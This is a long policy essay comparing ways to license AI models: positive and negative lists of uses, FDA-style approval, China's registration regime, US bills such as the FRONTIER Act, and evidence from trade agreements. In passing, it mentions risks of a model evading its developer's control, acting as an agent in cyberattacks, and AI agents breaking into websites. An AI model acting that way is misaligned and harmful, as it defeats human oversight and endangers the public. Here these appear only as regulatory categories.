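The FDA takes the first approach, approving a drug or medical device for an "intended use", which it infers from evidence such as labels, advertisements and what salespeople tell customers. A company that promotes an approved product for another purpose breaks the law. For a language model, the effect of such a list would depend almost entirely on how broadly each use was worded. "Analysing text" would cover identifying anonymous authors, while "checking the spelling of business letters" is so narrow that the list would need thousands of similar entries.

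Regulators could instead approve settings, meaning who may use the model and under what safeguards. They might allow a model to identify authors in public archives but not in personnel departments, or to run only on computers that its developer monitors. The deployment card in *Certified Safe* would set conditions like these.

Under the third approach, a regulator would approve a model up to a measured level of ability, much as an aircraft's certificate sets a maximum weight. The developer might use a test to show that the model gives a novice little help with making a pathogen. An update that raised the model's score above an agreed level would need a new approval. Customers could use the model for anything else, so nobody would have to list uses such as planning holidays and writing letters. This approach suits the dangers that Anderljung and colleagues worry about, but it would not protect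 the whistleblower unless someone had thought to test whether the model can identify authors.

The FDA's system would be much slower without two workarounds. One is off-label use, which lets doctors prescribe an approved drug for a purpose that the FDA has not approved. American drug law is stricter about what sellers may claim than about what doctors may prescribe. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21% of the prescriptions they studied were off-label, and that 73% of those had little or no scientific support.

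An AI law could copy this by forbidding the company to advertise author identification while letting customers try it. That would allow the historian to go ahead, but also the employer. Medicine can tolerate off-label use because doctors need their own licence and patients can sue them for malpractice, whereas most chatbot users have no licence that could be revoked.

The other workaround is a change plan, which Congress authorised in 2022 for medical devices. A manufacturer describes in its original application which changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what could go wrong. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. The agency published guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. Changes should generally stay within the device's intended use, so a company might retrain scan-reading software on images from a new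 machine but not teach it to diagnose another disease. A similar plan for a language model could cover routine updates, but not an ability its developer didn't expect.

### Where approval comes first

China requires approval before many AI services can reach the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, which Zhang (2024) discusses in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, took effect on 15 August 2023. Companies must pass a security assessment and register any public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Registration is officially only a filing, but in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept it before launching. Research and internal company tools are exempt.

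The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, counted 302 registered services at the end of 2024, up from 64 a year earlier, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Requiring approval has evidently not stopped a large industry from growing, although the totals leave out companies that failed or never applied. A 2024 technical standard listed the tests companies had to run. For example, a model had to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer.

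The register is a positive list of services. Once a service is on it, customers may ask for anything the law doesn't forbid, so uses fall under a negative list. The bans cover much more than safety. As Zhang notes, services must uphold "core socialist values" and may not produce content that undermines national unity. A government that can withhold approval from dangerous models can use the same power to block models it finds politically inconvenient.

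U.S. senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a licensing regime in 2023. Two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, backed the idea in *AI Licensing for a Better Future* and asked for the strictest scrutiny of the most capable models. The bill the senators introduced on 29 September 2025, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), is weaker. It would ban the release of any system trained with more than 10^26 operations unless its developer took part in a federal testing programme. The developer would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and would pay at least $1 million for each day it broke the rules.

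But the bill sets no pass mark. The Department of Energy would test the system and send the developer a report, and the developer could then release the model even if it had done badly. This would force disclosure, as Ayres and Gertner would want, without giving an official Kelsey's power to refuse approval. Congress could add that power later, because the department would have to recommend permanent rules to it within 360 days, including licensing requirements.

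The Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee the day it was introduced. Almost a year later, the sponsors were still asking congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent cases of AI agents breaking into public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before the November elections, and President Trump called the fear of AI taking over the world a hoax. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

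*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Ya Libnan, 2026) describes a compromise that other senators were discussing. It would let the Commerce Secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable precautions. Developers would bear the burden of proof only when asked, and could otherwise release models without permission. By late September those talks had stalled too, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

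### Objections and replies

Critics say that nobody can list every harmless use of a general-purpose model. Most supporters of licensing agree and don't try to. Malgieri and Pasquale would start with the most troubling practices of the largest companies, and Anderljung and colleagues would cover only frontier models. China registers the service instead of its uses. These are good replies, but each gives up part of the positive list, because whatever the law doesn't forbid is still allowed within the limits of the licence or outside the sensitive areas.

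A regulator also needs people who can judge the evidence. Malgieri and Pasquale would charge for licences, as the FDA charges drug companies, and would begin with systems that affect more than a million people. They don't want to exempt small firms altogether, because a start-up that grades students can do as much damage as a large company. Fees would pay for staff, but they wouldn't fix a shortage of experts.

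In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, but are better at judging whether a company's precautions are adequate than at writing detailed rules. This gives some support to listing what is permitted, because licensing could use that strength by having the developer make its case and officials criticise it. However, Schuett and colleagues conclude that regulators should begin with broad principles, supervise closely how companies follow them, and add specific rules as they learn. On their account, a detailed list of approved uses would come too early.

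Zhang objects to licensing chatbots at all. He argues that competition among chatbots and other sources of information can correct much of the bias and misinformation they produce, and that licensing would weaken that competition. This argument is reasonable for false news, which readers can compare with other reports. It doesn't work for instructions for making a weapon, because a second chatbot with better answers makes the problem worse. Zhang also accepts that competition may not protect privacy, which the whistleblower needs.

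The constitutional objection is harder to answer in the United States. Malgieri and Pasquale compare an AI licence to a permit for a parade, which regulates when and where people march but not what they say. They also cite a 2021 ruling against Clearview AI, a face recognition company that claimed a free-speech right to collect and analyse faces. An Illinois court found that the state's biometric privacy law did not favour any viewpoint and so had to meet only an intermediate standard of justification. This reasoning helps defend licences for face recognition more than licences for a model that produces text, especially if officials decide whether to approve the model by reading what it writes.

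Copying the FDA would not solve the problem. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a drug salesman who had promoted a medicine for unapproved uses. The judges held that the government could not punish a company or its representatives merely for promoting a lawful off-label use of an approved drug. If an AI law let customers go beyond the approved list, a developer could cite that case to defend advertising the unlisted uses.

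## The case for combining lists with open-ended duties

Both kinds of list are limited to uses that somebody has already thought of. Some proposals therefore pair a list with an open-ended duty, such as a duty to take reasonable care that a model does not cause a disaster. The list covers the dangers that officials already understand, and the duty covers the rest. The drawback is that a company has to work out for itself what the duty requires, and an official or a judge has to decide whether it was right.

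### Rules and standards

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compared how much work two kinds of law require. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, sets out in advance what drivers may do. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, leaves a judge to decide afterwards what was allowed. Rules take more work to write, because lawmakers must first study the roads, while standards take more work to apply, because every driver has to guess what a court would call excessive and every court has to decide.

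Whether a rule or a standard is better depends largely on how often the same situation comes up. If a rule costs *W* more to write than a standard but saves *s* each time somebody applies it, the rule is cheaper once the number of cases exceeds *W/s*. If the rule costs an extra $1 million to write and saves $10,000 per case, it becomes cheaper after 100 cases.

General-purpose AI has uses at both ends of this scale. Lenders assess the credit of millions of people, so detailed rules for AI credit scoring are worth writing. But nobody knows how many companies will want to use AI to identify anonymous authors, and officials can't study that ability before it appears. Kaplow's reasoning favours a standard for such a use at first. The first ruling gives other companies a precedent, and legislators can add the use to the list if cases multiply.

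The calculation is less helpful for disasters. A model that helps someone release a pathogen might produce only one case, which seems to favour a standard, but the ruling on whether the developer had been careful enough would come after people had died. For risks like this, somebody has to check the developer's judgement before the model is released.

Schuett and colleagues treat rules and standards (which they call principles) as two ends of a spectrum. A requirement that AI be safe and secure is at the standards end, and a requirement to test for dangerous capabilities by a set protocol is at the rules end. A company can follow the protocol exactly and still ignore any danger that the protocol doesn't test for. The right point on the spectrum can differ between requirements, and Schuett and colleagues accept that regulators could already write some specific rules.

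Schuett and colleagues' advice to begin with principles rests on seven assumptions, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices and can cope with uncertain law. They also assume that developers' incentives differ from the public interest, so they want close oversight and an urgent effort to build regulators' capacity. Without that oversight, each company would in effect write its own rules. They acknowledge that people who reject these assumptions might reasonably prefer more rules.

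*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains that regulators cannot simply reuse their existing tools. Policymakers designed those tools for AI with one task, such as screening job applicants or tenants. Such systems help make decisions about people, so they raise similar fairness questions in every industry. Testers can compare a system's predictions with known outcomes, using the kinds of input it will receive in practice, and others can repeat the tests.

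The same general-purpose model might screen tenants and write a children's story. Those uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. Wang and colleagues argue that regulators who target the model itself end up relying on these properties and writing rules that are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

They recommend that regulators target uses and their effects, rely on technical thresholds sparingly, and look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm. To prevent biological weapons, for example, regulators could require companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers. This is a good argument against using computing power to decide which models are dangerous. Targeting uses helps less with a model that escapes its developer's control, because there may be no user to regulate.

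### A list with a catch-all clause

Export control law has long combined a list with a catch-all clause, which brings unlisted items under control when they meet a general test. Under the EU's rules for goods with both civilian and military uses, an exporter needs a licence for any product on the list. It also needs one for an unlisted product if the authorities inform it that the product may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows an unlisted product is intended for such a purpose must tell the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence.

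The United States has similar powers, which let officials act before they write a new list entry. In August 2022 the government informed Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China. The letter reached one company, but it did so within days. General rules on advanced chips followed in October and gave every chipmaker a published test.

An AI law could likewise permit unlisted uses unless the developer knew that a customer planned a specified kind of harm. The company whose model identifies anonymous authors could keep serving historians, but would have to refuse an employer it knew was trying to identify a whistleblower.

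A company selling machine tools normally knows who is buying them and where they are going, but an AI company may have millions of customers whom it knows only by an email address. If it publishes a model's weights, it may know nothing about the users at all. A clause that depends on knowledge also rewards a company for not asking questions, though American export law limits this by treating deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge. Even so, a catch-all clause of this kind covers bad purposes but not abilities that neither the company nor the government has noticed, since neither would have a reason to invoke it.

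### A list with a duty to search

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is meant to close that gap by having developers look for risks. The code, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter specifies four systemic risks, fewer than in the first draft: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A signatory must assess all four for every model with systemic risk.

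The company must also search for other risks. It starts with five broad areas: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It lists the possible risks from its model in these areas, using research, reports of past incidents and what it knows about the model and similar ones. It then considers how each risk could arise and decides which are systemic.

The company follows the same procedure for the four specified risks and any it has added. It describes how the harm might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It compares the result with criteria for acceptable risk that it set in advance. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back. It reports its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office and keeps watching for new risks after release.

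If the developer noticed its model's ability to identify authors, it would have to consider the threat to fundamental rights, even though none of the specified risks covers it. It could still conclude that the harm was too limited to count as systemic, so the search might not protect the whistleblower. The company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so much depends on whether the AI Office has enough staff to challenge them and is willing to do so.

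### A general duty of care

In September 2026, US senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were working on an AI bill that did not centre on a list of approved or forbidden uses. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care, which would require them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

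The senators had not published any text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing. The talks stalled later that month.

American courts have long experience with duties of care. In 1947 the judge Learned Hand gave a formula: a party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose that a $10 million safeguard would remove a one-in-1,000 chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected loss is $50 million, so leaving out the safeguard is careless. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million and the developer may leave it out. Two competent experts could easily disagree about the probability of harm from a new AI model by more than a factor of ten.

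Negligence lawsuits also usually come after an injury. Officials with the power to block a release could act earlier, but they would have to make the same uncertain estimate without knowing the outcome.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) has a closed list of catastrophes and an open-ended test of what developers should do about them. Six House members, three from each party, sponsored the bill when Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

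The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to harm above the same thresholds as in Anthropic's later draft, 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
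- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Much of this came from the states. A federal draft from June largely followed the definition of catastrophic risk in recent state laws, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information already available elsewhere in much the same form. It would not protect the whistleblower, because identifying an author is not one of the three acts. It also would not cover a harm that built up slowly over many incidents.

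The open-ended part is the test of whether a developer has reduced these risks enough. The developer passes if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This test applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. They would have to hire an outside evaluator to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate, including for models used only internally. If a new ability invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the evaluator would have seven days to report it.

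Unlike Anthropic's draft, the bill requires evaluators to have a government licence. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining which tests it will use and how it will keep them up to date. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would have to find every element of the plan adequate, and to revoke the licence if technology made the methods obsolete. Evaluators would propose the detailed tests and officials would judge them, much as Schuett and colleagues recommend.

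The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for the safety plans that large developers must publish, and review those requirements every year. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan calls this rule-making authority "narrow". The Under Secretary could not add a fourth kind of catastrophe. The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Under Secretary could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a company train a dangerous model with less computing power than that, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

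### What the government could order

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could cover the whole model, or only certain customers, purposes or means of access. It could stop a company from developing the model, using it internally or releasing it.

The Secretary could begin with a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, after giving the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem. In an emergency, the Secretary could skip that step but would have to explain why in writing. The order would take effect at once and last no more than 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing within the first ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. At the hearing, the government would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

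A final order would require written findings and last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making new findings on the current facts. The developer could challenge the order in a federal court in Washington, which could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. Anyone who broke it could be fined up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

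No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If that was the reason for Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, the letter would have been unenforceable. But an official who gave a different reason, such as espionage, could still use export controls.

*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the government would learn about far more than it could stop. Developers would have to report a critical safety incident, such as theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours, even if no one was harmed. The government could issue an order only if there were a danger of imminent catastrophe.

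### From July to December 2026

The House sent the bill to two committees. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add a provision on containing models and pressed for the committee stage to begin in September. Binding safeguards made no progress in Congress that month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

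In November Lori Trahan, who had led the July bill with Obernolte, released a new version. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it added a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. The sponsors had needed to rewrite their list within four months, before it was even law. If it had been law, only Congress could have made the change.

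The new version also dropped the July bill's ban on stronger state laws about catastrophic risk. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan says they are still talking. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals that appeared at the start of December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet official safety standards. Trahan's bill is the least prescriptive of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

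None of the three bills had become law by 4 December, and all will lapse when the current Congress ends unless it passes them first. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November. Trahan's party will therefore control the agenda when the new Congress meets, though President Trump could still veto a bill.

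### Vagueness, discretion and hindsight

The FRONTIER Act's central test does not give developers the "clear rules of the road" that Rep. Jay Obernolte promised in his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. To apply it, an evaluator must weigh a model's benefits to science and business against a small chance of mass death, and there is no accepted method for doing this. Two licensed evaluators could study the same model and reach opposite conclusions.

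One reply is that developers would get an answer before anyone punished them. After a critical report, a developer has 14 days to explain what it will do, and the evaluator then has seven days to say whether that is enough. The July text sets no fine for failing the test itself, only for conduct such as refusing access to an evaluator or breaking the company's own published safety plan. The prison terms apply only to people who defy a specific order. This largely answers the complaint about fair warning, but it also weakens the duty, because a developer could receive a bad report and carry on until the danger became imminent.

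Critics of official discretion have a stronger case. The Commerce Secretary could overrule the Under Secretary, the bill's specialist, and courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Forty-five days is a long time in an industry where companies replace their best models every few months. Supporters can point to the written reasons, the burden of proof, the requirement to notify Congress within three days and the ban on a second provisional order on the same facts. Officials would be more restrained under the bill than they were in issuing the June order against Anthropic.

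The third objection is that people judge safety decisions more harshly once they know something went wrong. In 1995 the researchers Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski asked volunteers whether a city should have paid for a precaution against flooding. The precaution seemed necessary to 24% of those who judged the decision in advance, and to 57% of those who had the same evidence about the risk but also knew that a flood had happened. A developer that made a sensible decision under a duty of care could therefore lose in court after an accident.

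Regular assessments before an accident reduce this problem because they record what the developer and its evaluator knew at the time. Under the bill, however, evaluators would still be judged in hindsight. They would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, but would lose their licences if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give them a reason to recommend too many precautions, even though developers would be paying them.

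## Did the type of list change what trade agreements achieved?

No government has licensed the same AI models under both a positive list and a negative list, so nobody can compare the results directly. But trade negotiators have used both kinds of list since the 1990s, often for the same services. In the agreements that economists have scored, governments promised much more under negative lists, though economists disagree about whether the type of list was the reason.

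### Forty agreements compared

Adlung and Mamdouh compared 19 positive-list agreements with 21 negative-list agreements. All were bilateral or regional and involved members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Adlung and Mamdouh asked how far each government had gone beyond its GATS commitments in these agreements.

They divided each government's promises into about 1,240 entries, eight for each of the roughly 155 subsectors in a GATS schedule. An entry improved on GATS if the government made a promise where it had made none, dropped its limitations or eased some of them. An agreement's score is the share of entries that improved, averaged across the parties. Adlung and Mamdouh also counted the entries where a government promised less than it had in GATS.

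| Average share of entries | 19 positive-list agreements | 21 negative-list agreements |
|---|---|---|
| Market access, better than GATS | 26.6% | 57.9% |
| National treatment, better than GATS | 21.9% | 62.2% |
| Market access, worse than GATS | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| National treatment, worse than GATS | 3.5% | 4.7% |

Governments with negative lists thus improved about twice as many entries on market access and almost three times as many on national treatment. (The 21.9% appears to be a slip, since the 19 scores behind it average 23.5%, but the correction barely narrows the gap.)

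The scores count improvements without measuring their size. Raising a cap on foreign ownership from 49% to 51% counts as one improvement, and so does abolishing the cap. A better promise also doesn't always mean a more open market, because a government may be promising only what it already allows.

For AI, the bigger limitation is that the grid is based on a classification drawn up in 1991. The scores cover how governments treated services that negotiators could already name, but not what happened to services nobody had thought of, where the default for unlisted services matters most.

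### Reasons to doubt the comparison

Adlung and Mamdouh don't believe that negative lists caused the higher scores. They point out that some governments had much more room to improve. Costa Rica, El Salvador, Guatemala and Honduras had each made GATS commitments in only 17 to 29 subsectors. All four then signed negative-list agreements with Mexico that scored above 70% on both promises. A government with 20 subsectors in GATS can improve 87% of the grid by adding the other 135. Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, which signed several of the positive-list agreements together, already had 111 to 115 subsectors. They could add only a little over a quarter of the grid, and to improve further they had to remove limitations.

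This explains some of the gap but probably not most of it. Without the four Central American agreements, the negative-list average on market access falls only from 57.9% to 54.6%, although other governments in that group may also have had short GATS schedules. The negative-list agreement between the United States and Australia scored 54.1%, even though the United States had started with 110 subsectors.

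Negative-list agreements also fell below GATS more often. Some agreements contain a most-favoured-nation clause that lets a foreign supplier claim the GATS terms wherever they are better. After allowing for these clauses, 70% of the negative-list agreements still fell below GATS somewhere, compared with 48% of the positive-list ones. But an agreement counts as falling below GATS if even one entry is worse, and on average fewer than 5% of entries were, which doesn't cancel out improvements in more than half the grid. Limitations that apply to every sector, such as leaving out subsidies or the rules of state and provincial governments, could matter more. All the negative-list agreements and most of the positive-list ones had some that were stricter than in GATS, and the scores above leave out all limitations of this kind.

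The most serious difficulty is that governments chose their lists. A government that already meant to open its markets may have preferred a negative list, or a powerful partner may have insisted on both the list and the openness. Van der Marel and Miroudot (2012), in *The Economics and Political Economy of Going beyond the GATS*, studied why governments promise some partners more than they promised in GATS. In outline, they estimated

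*extra commitments = geography + bargaining position + economy + institutions + fixed effects*

where the fixed effects absorb whatever is peculiar to a country, its partner or the year. Inequality between the partners, market size, the supply of mid-skilled workers and the quality of institutions all helped to explain the extra commitments.

Van der Marel and Miroudot did not include the type of list in this model, so they cannot rule out an effect, but they give a reason to distrust simple averages. The United States, the most powerful negotiator in Adlung and Mamdouh's sample, was a party to eight of the 21 negative-list agreements and only one of the 19 positive-list agreements. American pressure could therefore have produced the negative-list group's extra commitments even if the type of list had no effect.

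The one American exception was the agreement with Jordan, which used a positive list and scored 17.6% on market access. The seven negative-list agreements that the United States signed with a single partner averaged 58.4%. This gap is weak evidence for negative lists because Jordan probably had less left to improve. It had joined the World Trade Organization only in 2000, the year before the agreement took effect, and new members usually have to make broad GATS commitments to get in.

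Japan's agreements allow another rough comparison. Its six positive-list agreements averaged 29.4% on market access, while its two negative-list agreements, with Chile and Mexico, each scored about 57%. But all six positive-list partners were in Southeast Asia, so the difference may again be partly due to the partners.

Individual agreements show that neither type of list guarantees a result. Korea and Singapore used a positive list in 2006 and scored 62.0% on market access, higher than ten of the 21 negative-list agreements. Mexico and Nicaragua used a negative list in 1998 and improved 0.6% of their entries. But such exceptions are rare. The second-highest positive-list score was 46.2%, for Japan and Singapore, and 17 of the negative-list agreements scored higher. Negative lists probably have some effect, but a smaller one than the averages suggest.

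### How much governments promised under one kind of list

Adlung and Mamdouh make a stronger case when they look at GATS itself, where governments used the same kind of list but made very different commitments. Moldova, which joined the WTO in 2001, made commitments in 147 of the roughly 155 subsectors. In more than 110 of them, its only limitation on three of the four ways of supplying a service was a minor one on land. The United States, Japan and the European Union had made commitments in 110, 112 and 115 subsectors. Moldova had to satisfy the existing members before it could join, while the larger economies had helped write the treaty and did not face that pressure.

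Governments also promised more at some times than at others, even though the type of list stayed the same. A commitment to open a market by a fixed future date is one sign of a serious promise, since a government doesn't need a deadline for what is already legal. Only 13% of governments made such commitments in the original GATS round. About 60% of participants did so in the 1997 talks on telecommunications, and 90% of the governments that joined between 1996 and 2012 did so on entry.

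In a parallel from AI legislation, the July version of the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft bill listed similar catastrophes. Their biggest difference was that only the first let officials suspend a model without persuading a judge.

Drafters can reproduce one type of list inside the other. In its agreements with Bahrain, Chile, Morocco and Singapore, the United States reserved the right, in every sector, to adopt any market-access measure consistent with its GATS obligations. That reservation brought the limits of the GATS, a positive list, into agreements that used negative lists. About 30 governments did the reverse, using their GATS schedules to promise that foreign financial firms already established in their countries could offer any new financial service.

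This lesson applies to AI licensing better than the average scores do, because it depends only on wording. A negative list that forbids "any use that seriously threatens a person's rights" could leave a developer as uncertain about a new use as a positive list would. A positive list that permits "any use of text analysis with no significant effect on individuals" could allow thousands of uses its drafters never imagined.

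Adlung and Mamdouh concede that a negative list can change the result by accident. Many ministries regulate services, and some may not realise that trade negotiators are making promises about their sector. If such a ministry says nothing, a negative list opens its sector, while a positive list leaves the government free to restrict it. Adlung and Mamdouh argue that accidental openness is a poor reason to choose a negative list. That is fair advice to negotiators, but the list still has this effect, and the effect would be much more common in AI law. A trade ministry can at least ask its colleagues which restrictions they want to keep, whereas AI regulators have no one to ask about an ability that a model has not yet shown.

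### The gap between promises and practice

Governments usually allow foreign firms more than they have promised. Suppose a country lets foreigners own all of a bank but has promised only that they can own at least 40%. It can cut the limit to 40% without breaking its promise. Trade economists call this gap "water" or "binding overhang".

The economists Ingo Borchert, Batshur Gootiiz and Aaditya Mattoo estimated that GATS commitments were 2.3 times more restrictive than actual policy. Adlung and Mamdouh add that the offers governments made in the next round of talks, mostly between 2003 and 2006, would have reduced the figure only to 1.9. So even when negotiating about openness, most governments would not promise to keep their markets as open as they already were.

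Governments had little reason to commit to keeping service sectors open. Van der Marel and Miroudot explain that exporters of services already saw foreign markets as open and did not press for guarantees. Regulators worried that a commitment would stop them from setting standards later. A government that left a sector off its list could keep admitting foreign firms and change its mind if something went wrong.

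This record gives some support to the fear that officials would write too short a list of permitted AI uses. An official who approves a use of AI may be blamed if it turns out badly, as may the person who signs a binding promise. Still, the figure of 2.3 can't be used to predict how many harmless uses a licensing law would forbid. Leaving a sector off a GATS schedule does a government almost no harm, but if officials left a popular use off a list of permitted uses, developers and their customers would complain at once. Officials would therefore be under much more pressure to lengthen the list, though mostly from people with money at stake.

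### What a guarantee is worth

Later studies have examined whether firms trade more when a government promises not to tighten its rules. The OECD's *The Value of Market Access and National Treatment Commitments in Services Trade Agreements* (2018) covers GATS and 95 regional agreements. It scores commitments on a scale that rises from no commitment, to a promise weaker than current policy, to a promise to keep current policy, to complete openness. Commitments with a ratchet clause score higher than those that only preserve current policy.

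Moving from the average GATS commitment to the average commitment in a regional agreement could raise trade between two countries by as much as 12% in telecommunications, 10% in financial services and 8% in professional services. The main estimates for computer and transport services were also positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Governments seldom gave a partner better terms than they gave everyone else, so most of the estimated benefit came from making existing openness more secure.

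Removing a barrier may still do more than promising not to raise one. Ciuriak and Lysenko, in a 2016 paper cited by the OECD, estimated that removing actual barriers has about twice the effect of closing the gap between promises and practice. Albert and Tucci, in another 2016 paper, found the two effects closer to equal.

In *Market Access Uncertainty and Trade in Services*, Egger, Francois and colleagues (2025) find that existing services agreements have had no significant effect on trade outside the EU's single market. They think this unsurprising, since many agreements repeat the weak promises in GATS or make weaker ones. They also find that countries trade fewer services where the gap between governments' promises and their actual policies is larger. In their model, world trade in services would grow by 12.65% and world output by 0.72% if governments bound themselves to their current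 policies.

The two studies agree that a credible promise has value but disagree about how much of it governments have delivered. Neither isolates the effect of the type of list. The OECD researchers converted negative-list agreements to the same grid as positive-list ones, so a promise got the same score under either type of list.

An AI developer may spend years and billions of dollars on a model before selling anything, so it would presumably value a similar promise. But a negative list in an ordinary statute would not provide one, because legislators could add a prohibition the following year and the developer would have no treaty partner to object on its behalf. The trade estimates would be relevant only if an AI law also restricted later changes, which would be a drawback if a permitted use proved dangerous.

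### Why governments keep the same list

Governments tend to reuse the type of list they have used before. In *Hubs of Governance*, Kim and Manger (2016) treated trade agreements signed by Asia-Pacific countries as a growing network and used simulations to test whether a country's earlier choice of list affected its later ones. They found that earlier choices strongly shaped later ones (path dependence), and that this influenced how each approach spread through the region.

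Kim and Manger base their explanation on information. Information might matter because a government writing its first negative list has to search its laws for every restriction it wants to keep, but can reuse most of that work in the next agreement. Officials also learn how courts and trading partners interpret a particular format.

Governments' habit of reusing the same type of list makes the 40 agreements harder to interpret. A government that uses a negative list because it did so last time may not have chosen it to suit an ambitious deal, which weakens one of Adlung and Mamdouh's objections. But the type of list is then tied to particular countries, so differences between those countries can be mistaken for effects of the list.

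Other lawmakers will probably copy the first AI licensing laws. American legislators took the FRONTIER Act's thresholds for a catastrophe from Californian law, though that is only one example and concerns thresholds rather than types of list. A legislature can also rewrite its own laws without a partner's consent, which it can't do with a treaty. Even so, a list format chosen in a hurry could outlast the models it was written for.

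### Mixed agreements

Trade negotiators have lately become less committed to one type of list. The EU long preferred positive lists but used a negative list in its agreement with Canada, which took effect provisionally in 2017. Australia and China used different types of list for services in their 2015 agreement. Indonesia accepted a negative list in its 2020 agreement with Australia but wrote part of its reservations as a positive list of what it would allow.

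Adlung and Mamdouh started with 56 agreements and compared only the 40 that used one approach throughout, leaving out the mixed ones. A legislator therefore cannot use their averages to predict how a mixed AI law would perform, even though most serious proposals for AI combine several kinds of rule.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade agreement among 15 Asia-Pacific countries, may provide a better test. It took effect in 2022 and let each country choose its own kind of list for services. Eight countries, including New Zealand, Vietnam and China, chose positive lists but must replace them with negative ones. Most have six years from when the agreement took effect, and the three poorest have up to fifteen. Economists can then compare what the same government promised the same partners under each kind of list. The test won't be perfect, because a government that agreed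 to switch may also have been planning to open its markets. But if governments promise little more in the new lists than they did in the old ones, Adlung and Mamdouh's case will be much stronger.

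## China's move from case-by-case approval to negative lists

China, one of the countries due to switch lists under the Asia-Pacific agreement, has made a similar change in its own law. Until 2013 a foreign company needed official approval for almost every investment there, and now it needs approval only in listed fields. This is a closer precedent for AI licensing than a trade agreement, because China's lists bind companies directly.

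### Approval for everyone

From 1995 the Chinese government published a catalogue of industries in which it encouraged, restricted or prohibited foreign investment. Any industry missing from the catalogue counted as "permitted", but unlike under a negative list, this meant only that officials were free to approve an application. A foreign company still had to submit its contract or articles of association to the commerce ministry or a local office, which had up to 90 days to decide on a wholly foreign-owned business. The company usually had to apply again to raise its capital, transfer shares or enter a new line of business.

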